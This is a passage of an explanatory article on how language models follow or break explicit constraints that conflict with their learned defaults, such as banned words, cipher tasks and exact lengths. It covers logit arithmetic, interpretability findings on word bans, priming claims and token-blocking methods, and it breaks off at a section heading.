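# Explicit constraints and learned defaults: when language models follow instructions that go against their training

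## What a constraint competes with inside a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text by calculating, from the words so far, which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Users often attach conditions to their requests, asking for a menu without nuts, a summary in exactly three paragraphs, or a description of Paris that never names the city. Each of these conditions is a constraint, an explicit requirement in the prompt (the text the user supplies) that an output either meets or violates. The model's default is what it would most likely produce without the constraint. Research papers also call this the prior, a term from statistics for what one expects before looking at the evidence.

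An explicit constraint often matches the model's learned default. A user who asks for a limerick in five lines would have got five lines anyway. The informative cases are those where the constraint and the default conflict, and understanding them requires some idea of how the model gets from prompt to answer.

### From prompt to next token

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities using the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit for token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. After "She stirred sugar into her", the tokens for "tea" and "coffee" have high probabilities, and the token for "piano" has a probability close to zero. The program picks one token, either at random according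 to these probabilities or by always taking the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A language model has no separate channel for rules. Unless an engineer adds an external filter, an instruction such as "do not mention Paris" is part of the prompt like any other text, and it can affect the output only by changing the logits.

The logits depend on training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually followed a higher probability next time. Continuations that are common in the text therefore become likely. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) notes that models with no other training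 also write grammatical sentences, make predictions in line with facts about the world and, given the right prompt, answer questions.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers and use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This training produces most of the model's tendency to follow instructions, along with habits that no particular user asked for, such as breaking answers into lists, putting comments in code and answering questions correctly.

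An experiment with recipes suggests how easily training can install such a habit. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write recipes for 900 dishes. A program replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed substitutes, and Agarwal fine-tuned the model on the cleaned recipes. No training prompt mentioned a ban. On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists free of all five ingredients rose from 4% to about 90%. A second version, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for leaving the five out, did about as well.

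Agarwal calls this avoidance a constraint, but no prompt states it, so it is a new default. Like other defaults, it interfered when the user wanted the opposite. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would typically put in the traditional dish, the original model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes, the fine-tuned model for 36% and the reinforcement version for 14%. The training was narrow and the model small, so the percentages are no guide to commercial assistants, but broader training could plausibly cause the same kind of interference.

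A constraint can compete with four kinds of default. The simplest is a likely word, such as "Paris" after a question about the capital of France. The second is a habit of style, like the bulleted list or the em dash, which can appear anywhere in an answer. The third is the goal that usually goes with a task. Quiz questions call for right answers, so a request for a wrong one goes against nearly every quiz in the training text, and against post-training as well. The fourth is a familiar solution, such as the pine nuts in pesto or the back-and-forth trips in the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. A model may give those trips even when someone has changed the puzzle so that a single crossing is enough.

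These kinds overlap, since a familiar solution consists of likely words, but they differ in how much a constraint has to change. A model can avoid "Paris" by shifting probability at one or two tokens, but to solve the altered river puzzle it has to abandon a whole sequence of steps, each of which makes the next more likely.

### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic; nobody measured them. Suppose that an instruction not to use some word lowers that word's logit by 3 relative to the alternatives, whatever the context. A drop of 3 divides the odds of the word by $e^3$, which is about 20. If the default probability is $p$, the new one is

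$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-3}}{p\,e^{-3} + (1 - p)}.$$

| Default probability of the word | Probability after the instruction |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 |

The same instruction nearly rules out a word that starts with a probability of 0.20, but it leaves a word that starts at 0.95 with a probability of 0.49. A program that always picks the most probable token would still print the second word unless a single alternative had almost all of the remaining 0.51. Lowering the word's probability from 0.95 to 0.01 would take a drop of about 7.5 in its log-odds.

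A banned word is also more likely to appear in a longer answer. If the word still has a probability of 0.012 at each of fifty places, and the chances are independent, it has about a 45% chance of appearing at least once. A ban on a habit of style can therefore fail even when the habit is weak at every point.

Real instructions weaken the default by different amounts on different prompts, not by a constant as in the illustration. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found that suppression in one 7-billion-parameter model varied widely between prompts with similar default probabilities. The illustration only gives a reason to expect more violations where the default is strong.

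### Embers of Autoregression

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential statement of that expectation. Autoregression is the technical name for next-word prediction, and the embers are the traces it leaves when people use a model for something else. The first version of the paper tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covered five models and eleven tasks. A short mechanical procedure can solve most of the tasks, such as reversing a list, counting words, forming acronyms or decoding a simple cipher. The procedure is the same whether the right answer is ordinary text or odd text.

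The researchers prepared three sets of messages for the cipher, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The first set contained ordinary sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, keeping the grammar intact. For the third, they shuffled those altered sentences into nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. The smaller GPT-3.5 showed the same trend.

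In a further test, the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to something improbable but grammatical, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct one. For example, GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with "changed" in a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons". When models counted the words in a list, accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, the numbers that appear most often in text.

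McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the candidate is as text, regardless of the message. For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every candidate except the right one, so the second should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are never that exact, so several candidates fit to some degree, and the more probable text among them has the advantage. This explanation can hold even if the network doesn't carry out the calculation internally, because it predicts only that the mistakes will look as if the network did.

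The paper claims that improbable outputs are harder for models, not impossible. Its main tests used plain prompts without step-by-step working, and its analysis set post-training aside. Most constraints also leave a model more freedom than a cipher, which has only one correct output. "No nuts", for example, leaves thousands of acceptable menus, so a model has many ways around its default. Whether the effect carries over to such constraints has to be checked case by case.

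The effect is weaker in reasoning models, which post-training has taught to write out intermediate steps before the final answer, but it doesn't disappear. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview. Its cipher accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. Unusual versions of a task were mostly no longer a problem. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from second letters (99.9% correct) as well as from first letters (100%). But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, the model did clearly worse at reverse alphabetical order than at normal alphabetical order.

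Extra reasoning can even give a model another chance to fall back on its default. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 working on a shift cipher and repeatedly questioning its answer because the output "does not make sense in English". This observation comes from individual transcripts. Both models are now old, and the scores, which date from 2024, do not show how current systems would perform.

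Other researchers have tried to observe the default without task evidence competing with it. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 guess the answer to a cipher before it received the coded word, and recorded the logits of the possible answers. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives models random strings of letters and has them estimate how far a cipher has shifted each string. Since the strings encode nothing, all 26 possible shifts are equally plausible, and a steady preference for some shifts can only come from the model.

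### Three reasons for the same violation

Suppose a user asks a model for a dessert recipe without nuts and gets a marzipan tart. The model may have failed to register the constraint, perhaps because it appeared much earlier in a long conversation. It may have registered the constraint but lacked the information that marzipan is made from almonds. Or it may have had both and still produced the tart because it defaulted to the usual recipe. The user can't tell these cases apart from the tart alone. Repeating the rule might fix the first and listing forbidden ingredients might fix the second, but neither would necessarily help much against a strong default.

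One way to tell such failures apart is to read the model's written reasoning. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sorts failures by the stage at which the process first goes wrong. The reasoning may omit or misstate a relevant instruction, it may include the instructions but draw the wrong conclusion about which ones apply, or it may get both right and the final answer still fails to comply. The scheme was built for conflicts between instructions, where both demands are in the text and a rule of precedence can decide between them. A habit is different because nobody in the conversation has asked for it, but the first and last stages still apply when an instruction conflicts with one. Reasoning may itself contribute to the first kind of failure. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) examines how writing out a chain of thought can shift a model's attention away from the constraints in the prompt.

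*AGENTIF* (2025), a test of instructions for AI agents, provides the nearest evidence on models not knowing what a constraint covers. Some of its rules apply only under a condition, and its error analysis separates cases where the model failed to recognise that the condition held from cases where the condition held and the model still broke the rule. Missing a condition is not quite the same as missing the almonds in marzipan, but in both cases the model has the rule and fails to apply it.

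The clearest example of a default overriding a task the model has registered comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked Llama 3 to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place. The model wrote out the right letters, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but answered "infield". Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt significantly improved accuracy on some tasks of this kind. Light fine-tuning did too, even on answers absent from the fine-tuning data, but it helped less on tasks such as multiplication, where no answer is familiar enough to bias the model much. Both results suggest that the model already had the information it needed.

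Asking a model to repeat its constraints is an easier but weaker test. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with hard constraints, then sent follow-up messages urging them to make the proposal more novel or add a component. The models restated the briefs with 97.3% accuracy, yet many of the proposals no longer complied. The number depends heavily on the LLM judge, the language model used to decide whether an output meets a constraint. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs that broke a constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% to 93.4% across the seven models; with GPT-5.4 it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The brief was still in the conversation, so a model could restate it by copying. Part of the pressure to break the constraints also came from the user's later requests, so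 the experiment rules out forgetting but doesn't show that a learned default caused the violations.

Some recorded violations have none of these causes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorted 5,267 failures on a rule that forbids a certain letter. GPT-5.2 had 493 failures, of which 443 were refusals that described the task as infeasible and used the letter in the explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 628, of which 566 were genuine attempts that broke the rule. A verifier, a program that checks outputs by fixed rules, counts both kinds of response as violations because both contain the letter.

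## Forbidding the most likely word

Conflict between a constraint and a default is easiest to measure when the constraint bans a single word, because the default is then a probability that anyone with access to the model can compute. Given "The largest planet in our solar system is ___", a model assigns some probability to "Jupiter". Adding "Do not use the word 'Jupiter' in your answer" to the prompt changes that probability, and the size of the change measures the instruction's effect. Rana made this comparison for 2,500 prompts and then examined the model's internals to find where the ban succeeds or fails.

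The first version of the paper, from January 2026, had errors in the probability measure, the internal measurements and the statistics. Rana has since rerun every experiment with corrected code. The new results do not support some of the original's most quotable claims, including the claim that 87.5% of violations occur because naming a word primes the model to say it. The results below are the corrected ones unless marked otherwise.

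### Semantic pressure

The 2,500 prompts each call for one word and fall into five categories: idioms ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___"), facts, common sense ("You use scissors to ___ paper"), creative completions and surreal sentences. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two versions of each prompt, one with the ban and one without. Both versions asked for a one-word answer. With the ban, Rana sampled 16 random answers per prompt, 40,000 in all, and a program checked each one for the forbidden word.

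Rana calls the strength of the default semantic pressure, written $P_0$. It is the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing forbids it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{s \in S(X)} P(s \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{the word ends there} \mid \text{prompt}, s).$$

Here $X$ is the word and $S(X)$ is the set of its written forms, such as "Jupiter", "jupiter" and "JUPITER", with and without a leading space. The second factor keeps "cutting" from counting as "cut". $P_1$ is the same probability with the ban in the prompt.

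Violations become more common as pressure rises. The fitted curve is

$$\text{violation rate} = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The expression in brackets is about −2.67 at $P_0 = 0.1$, which gives a violation rate of 6%, and about −0.47 at $P_0 = 0.9$, which gives 39%. The table compares the curve with the measured rates. Its last column shows the rates under the constant logit shift from the earlier illustration, with the shift set to 2.44 to match the bottom row.

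| Pressure $P_0$ | Prompts | Measured violations | Fitted curve, at the midpoint | Constant shift, at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% | 17% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% | 44% |

The midpoints only roughly approximate the pressures inside each range, but the constant shift is too far off for that to matter. It predicts almost no violations at low pressure, and would predict even fewer than the table shows if we accounted for Rana's sampling settings, which discard the least likely tokens, up to a tenth of the total probability. A smaller shift could match the 5.4% in the top row, but it would then predict violations 82% of the time at $P_0 = 0.9$, about twice the measured rate. The ban's effect must therefore vary widely between prompts.

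The curve fits average violation rates well but is poor at predicting whether the model will violate the instruction on a single prompt. Its pseudo-R² is only 0.165, where 0 means that pressure doesn't help predict violations and 1 means that it predicts them perfectly. The model avoided even the forbidden words with the highest pressure more than half the time.

It is also not entirely clear what pressure measures. Probabilities sum to one, so a word with a pressure of 0.95 leaves only 0.05 for all the alternatives together, and sometimes none of them is good. For example, "Au" is the only chemical symbol for gold, so a model that has to answer in one word without using it must either give a wrong answer or avoid the question. Some violations at high pressure may occur because the model has no good alternative, and a model writing a paragraph would have more options.

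### Some bans work almost completely

Rana calls the drop from $P_0$ to $P_1$ suppression. Rana sorted the prompts by whether the model broke the ban when it always took the most probable token. It broke the ban on 624 prompts and followed it on 1,876. Among prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, there were 438 failures and 465 successes. In this group, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures.

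Part of that gap results from sorting the prompts into successes and failures. A prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is still the most likely one, which requires a fairly high $P_1$. If the word's probability starts at 0.8 or more, a success requires a $P_1$ below roughly 0.5, and so a drop of at least roughly 0.3, whatever the model does internally. Rana acknowledges the problem, and comparing prompts of equal pressure doesn't remove it.

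But the sorting does not require a drop as large as 0.90. That drop leaves the word with an average probability of at most 0.10, compared with at least 0.61 in the failures. The 44% violation rate at high pressure is therefore largely a mixture of prompts where the model nearly always produces the word and prompts where it rarely does. This also helps explain the poor fit for single prompts, since two words with a pressure of 0.95 can end up in opposite groups.

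### The last six layers

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and each token passes through them in order. At every position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. First an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward step transforms the information at that position. After layer 27, a final matrix turns the list into logits.

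Rana began with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix after each layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The forbidden word has almost no probability through most of the network. Its probability rises in the late layers, and differs between failures and successes in layers 22 to 27.

The logit lens gives the place of the split but not the step responsible for it. For that, Rana used direct logit attribution, which takes advantage of the fact that the final residual stream is a sum of everything the layers have added. If $c$ is the list of numbers added by one step, its contribution to the logit of the forbidden word $X$ is

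$$\frac{\gamma \odot c}{\mathrm{rms}(h)} \cdot W_U[X],$$

where $h$ is the final residual stream, $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of its entries, $\gamma$ is a fixed set of scaling factors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_U[X]$ is the row of the final matrix that belongs to the first token of $X$. The contributions of all the steps, plus that of the initial input, add up to the word's logit.

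In every late layer, the feed-forward step raises the word's logit, with or without the ban. In layer 27, for high-pressure prompts with the ban in place, it raised the logit by an average of 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. The attention step lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, both steps had nearly the same effect in the two groups. A successful ban thus seems to work mainly by weakening the feed-forward step's effect, and partly by strengthening attention's. The two differences add up to about 3.2 logits, which would make the word's odds 24 times higher in failures if the competing words had the same logits in both groups.

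Attribution only tallies contributions, so Rana also intervened in the computation. Activation patching runs the model on the prompt with the ban, but at the position where the answer begins, it replaces the residual stream after one layer with the one recorded from the prompt without the ban. If the word's probability changes, the replaced residual stream was carrying some of the ban's effect. Rana did this for 250 prompts, 50 from each pressure range, half of them failures and half successes.

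| Layers patched | The word's probability in successes | The word's probability in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | hardly changes (less than 0.01) | hardly changes (less than 0.01) |
| 18 and 19 | rises by 0.01 to 0.03 | falls by 0.01 at most |
| 20 to 23 | rises by 0.01 to 0.06 | falls by 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 24 and 25 | rises by 0.02 to 0.07 | falls by 0.14 to 0.15 |
| 26 and 27 | rises by 0.24 to 0.38 | falls by 0.11 to 0.14 |

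The rise of 0.38 in the last row is only another measure of the suppression in these successes. Nothing follows layer 27 except the final matrix, so replacing the residual stream there restores the answer the model gives without the ban. The earlier rows show that in failures, most of the effect is in place by layers 20 to 23. In successes, patching any layer before 26 changes little, probably because later attention steps can still read the ban from elsewhere in the prompt and apply it again.

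The falls in the last column mean that, on average, the ban had raised the word's probability in the failures. This is consistent with the drop of 0.19 in high-pressure failures because the patching sample gives equal weight to all five pressure ranges, and at low pressure a word can only become the top answer if the ban has made it more probable.

Patching the attention output of a single layer changed the probability by 0.10 at most, so no single attention step accounts for the whole effect. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had found a mechanism similarly spread across many components in Llama-2, an older model from Meta. They split the smallest version into 1,057 components and found that about 35 were enough to reproduce the whole effect of a ban. These were 28 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) and 7 feed-forward steps. The heads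 worked in different ways, and the researchers could not fully explain any of them.

The researchers could, however, trick the model into suppressing a word that wasn't banned. One head responded strongly to the word "California" even when the ban was on something else. With an irrelevant ban on "floor", the model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the researchers changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the figure fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer. The same trick worked on the 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers found no equivalent for the 70-billion version, but they searched it less thoroughly.

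### Does naming a word prime it?

In a 1987 psychology experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, and the instruction tended to bring the bear to mind. Many users believe language models have the same weakness. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) stated the strong version of this belief, that mentioning a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to raise it even when the prompt forbids it.

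Priming in this sense means that $P_1$ is greater than $P_0$, which Rana's data can test directly. The ban raised the word's probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes, and the figures are similar for single-token words (30% and 12%). In total, the ban raised the probability on about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or one in six. The model failed on about 41% of those prompts, against 22% of the rest. So this kind of priming exists and is associated with failure, but it is the exception. In another 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 but the model still used the word. In the remaining 32.9%, the ban changed the probability little.

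The first version based its much higher figure partly on attention patterns. It treated the model's paying more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not" as a sign of priming. It found this pattern in most failures but did not check the successes. In the corrected version, the pattern appears in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so it can't be what makes a ban fail.

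*Forbidden Facts* suggests why the pattern is so common. In Llama-2, the ten heads that did most to suppress the forbidden word gave it 19.6% of their attention on average, while the remaining heads gave it 0.9%. A head needs information about which word to suppress, and attending to that word is the obvious way to get it. Heavy attention to the forbidden word may therefore be a sign that suppression is working.

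Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) reported a stronger version of the white bear effect in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt named a topic, added "do not mention" and a word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers then measured the word's probability. In most of the models, the word was more probable soon after the ban than after a long stretch of text, which they call ironic rebound. GPT-OSS-20B, the most recent of the larger models, showed little or none.

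This measure compares the same forbidding prompt at different distances, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ban. A word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again, whatever the text said about it. Testing the popular claim requires comparing a prompt with the ban to one without it. The paper defines a score of that kind, but its main result uses the average at the longest distances as the baseline. This makes the average rebound at those distances zero by construction, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that rebound intensifies with longer distractors.

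Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads one at a time and found the strongest amplifiers of the forbidden word in layers 12 to 17, much earlier than the late layers Rana identified. Both findings could be right, because direct logit attribution credits whichever step finally writes to the output, and a head in the middle of the network can act by changing what the late feed-forward steps receive. The two studies also used different models.

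A weaker form of the claim, that a forbidden concept stays active inside the model, has better support. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's internal activations. They tested prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with a request to include a white bear, with a ban on mentioning one, and with a ban that only described the animal ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"). For Llama 3, the average detection score was 0.14 with no instruction, 0.55 with the descriptive ban and 0.77 with the request. The order was the same for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote an unrelated sentence while instructed to think, or not to think, about a word such as "aquariums". The instruction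 not to think about the word left a stronger trace of it than no instruction did, but a weaker one than the instruction to think about it.

None of this shows that banning a word makes the model more likely to write it. A program can hardly avoid a word without representing it, and the strong psychological effect would require the banned word to be more active than the requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for this difference and did not find it consistently.

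Their behavioural result needs a correction, though. They report that the concept appeared by name in 10% of outputs with no instruction and in none with a direct ban. But their method excludes outputs that broke the ban, and the zero is based on 375 outputs, while each condition that did not forbid the concept has 408. If the 33 missing outputs all broke the ban, the true rate under the ban was about 8%, only slightly lower than with no instruction.

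Rana recommends not naming the word, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but leaves testing this to future work. The closest evidence comes from Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, where 28 outputs are missing for the ban that only described the concept and 33 for the ban that named it. If these were all violations, leaving out the name made almost no difference. A broader ban also forbids more than the user wanted, and may still leave "Paris" as the most likely word.

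### Larger models and longer answers

Nobody seems to have repeated Rana's experiment on a larger or newer model. Rana was the sole author and tested one 7-billion-parameter model with one-word answers. The slope of the curve could be quite different in current commercial systems.

*Forbidden Facts* compared model sizes within the Llama-2 family. It asked for a fact while forbidding either the correct answer or an unrelated word, so every prompt contained a ban. Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of about 1,100 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 18,000 in the 13-billion model and 6,000 in the 70-billion model. Even the smallest cut would take a word from a probability of 0.95 to less than 0.02. But the researchers kept only prompts where the ban had cut the odds at least a hundredfold, so the figures show how strong a ban can be when it works and don't measure how often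 it fails. The model usually gave the next candidate on its list instead, but if its top answers were "Football", "Futbol" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" reliably produced "Tennis" rather than "Futbol".

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model was given a secret word, told not to mention it or hint at it, and asked to write a short story. The paper reports that the word never appeared in any condition, including one where the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy. Words like "bracket" or "Tuesday" are unlikely to come up in a short story anyway. In Rana's terms, the pressure was low, so the result doesn't show what these models do when the forbidden word is the natural answer.

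The secret word still influenced the stories. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. To measure this influence, Holtzman and West showed a second copy of the model two stories written with different secret words and asked which story went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | No secrecy instruction | "Do not mention this word, reference it, or hint at it" | "Actively avoid any themes, imagery, or word choices" linked to it |
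|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |

The instruction to keep the secret lowered the score by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strong priming claim would predict a rise, but none of these five models showed one. Scores far below 50% are a different problem. A model that tries hard to avoid a subject writes conspicuously far from it, as Opus did when it had to hide "patience" and wrote about a man hurling a plate at the kitchen wall. The guesser then picks the wrong story so often that reversing its answers gives a good chance of finding the right one.

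A user who only wants a word left out may not mind if a story's themes still reflect it. Those themes matter if the ban is meant to protect information, because a check for the literal word would pass all of these stories. To keep out the word itself, Rana suggests filtering the output afterwards. Developers can also block the word's tokens, as *Don't Say It!* (2026) did for the game of Taboo.

### "Do not", "never" and "avoid"

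People who believe that naming a word primes it often conclude that negative instructions are bad in general and that users should say what they want instead. That is a separate claim, which researchers can test by phrasing one requirement in several ways. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for answers of an exact length, between 5 and 12 words, and changed only the phrasing. The results are averages over eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

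| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Two of the negative wordings did about as well as the positive one, and another positive wording did badly. In a further test with nine of the models, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" reached 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the plain instruction and 33.8% for the worst "avoid" sentence. Zhan and colleagues conclude that length, word order and other features of the sentence matter along with negation. The phrase "exactly N words" appears in all the wordings that did well and in none that did badly,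 so part of the effect may be that models have seen that phrase more often. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

Coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit software, can be even more sensitive to how a rule is worded. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. The direct version required the agent to add a certain comment to every Python function it wrote or changed, while the negative version began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". Claude Sonnet 5 followed the direct version in 71.6% of sessions and the negative one in 17.3%. The more capable Claude Opus 5 followed them in 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two open models followed neither version more than 7% of the time.

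The Sonnet result is large, but it comes from one rule and one sentence per style. The negative sentence is also a double negative that requires an action, while a ban on a word only requires leaving the word out. The comparison is a reason to prefer a direct instruction when the user wants something done, but it provides little evidence about how to phrase a ban.

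## Three ways to enforce a ban, compared in the game of Taboo

A ban in a prompt affects the forbidden word's logit only indirectly. People with more access to the model can change the logit directly or edit the internal activations that produce it.

The game Taboo is a convenient test of all three methods because the describer has to obey a ban and still give helpful clues. One player describes a target word without using it or any related words listed on a card, and another player tries to guess the target. *Clembench* (2023) had already tested chat models on the game, giving higher scores to descriptions that needed fewer guesses.

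*Don't Say It!* took 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, gave the descriptions. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B with and without its written reasoning. Each description could have up to 30 words. A verifier counted a violation if the description contained a forbidden word or another form of it, such as a plural.

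In the first method, the researchers listed the forbidden words in the prompt and told the model not to use them or any word with the same root.

### Blocking tokens

A hard block sets the logit of a forbidden token to minus infinity before the program turns the logits into probabilities, so the token can never appear. This is a simple case of constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a program may pick. A logit bias is gentler. It adds a fixed number to a token's logit, and a negative number makes the token less likely.

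Suppose a model has written "The capital of France is" and has the following probabilities for the next token. The numbers in the first column are invented.

| Next token | No intervention | Hard block on "Paris" | Logit of "Paris" lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0 | 0.026 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.487 |
| Lutetia | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.195 |
| all others | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.292 |

The hard block removes the 0.80 assigned to "Paris" and scales up the remaining 0.20 until it sums to one, so "the" goes from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. Lowering the logit by 5 multiplies the weight of "Paris" by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. That leaves "Paris" with 0.0054 out of a new total of 0.2054, a probability of 2.6%.

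Unlike an instruction, a block doesn't depend on how the model interprets it. But it only removes a token, and the model is still about to name the capital of France. The most likely next token is now "the", which could easily begin "the City of Light". The probability of "Lutetia", the Roman name for the city, has risen from 4% to 20%. A user who wanted the city left out altogether would have to keep extending the block.

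| What a block on the token "Paris" lets through | Example | Problem with blocking that too |
|---|---|---|
| Other spellings | "PARIS", "paris" | Few side effects, but the list has to be complete |
| Word pieces | "Par" followed by "is" | Blocking "Par" can also remove "Park" and "Parliament" |
| Inflections and derived words | "Parisian", "Parisians" | Needs a list or a program for each language |
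| Synonyms and descriptions | "Lutetia", "the French capital" | The list has no natural end |

Suppressing word pieces causes the most collateral damage because many words share them. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes biases, learned to make a model more accurate, that suppressed fragments such as "ime" and "reet". These fragments mean nothing alone, but they occur in words like "time" and "street" that were associated with worse answers.

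A constraint such as "no nuts" can't be expressed as a block on words, because it concerns what is in the food. Blocking the word "nuts" would still permit marzipan, and it would stop the model from writing "contains no nuts".

The researchers tried two kinds of block in the Taboo experiment. For the first, a program listed the banned tokens before the model started writing. It banned every token that started with a forbidden stem or formed the start of one, an average of 469 tokens per card out of a vocabulary of 262,145. The card for *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, forbids the phrase *per la miseria*. Because this phrase contains *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"), the program banned 2,171 tokens on that card, including common function words and unrelated tokens like *larghezza* ("width").

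The second kind of enforcement let the model write freely and checked each word after it was complete. If the word matched a forbidden stem, the program went back to the start of the word, blocked the word's first token at that position, and let the model continue. The tokens *Per* and *la* stayed available everywhere else.

With only a few forbidden words per card, even the cruder method did little visible harm. It does much worse with long lists. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) banned thousands of words and phrases that language models overuse in fiction. When they applied a logit bias of −100, in effect a hard block, to 8,000 patterns in Gemma 3 12B, the quality of its stories fell to 28 out of 100, as judged by GPT-5, and the text became repetitive and incoherent. A backtracking program that waited for the whole pattern to appear removed all the banned patterns without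 lowering the quality score, but frequent backtracking cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

The same program can apply a soft ban, which divides the probability of a pattern's first token by a chosen factor. The pattern can still appear if that probability remains high, so a model under a general ban on "tapestry" can still use the word when a user asks for an essay about tapestries. But a soft ban also brings back the problem of strong defaults, because the banned words that still appear are the ones the model finds most probable at that point.

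### Steering the internal representations

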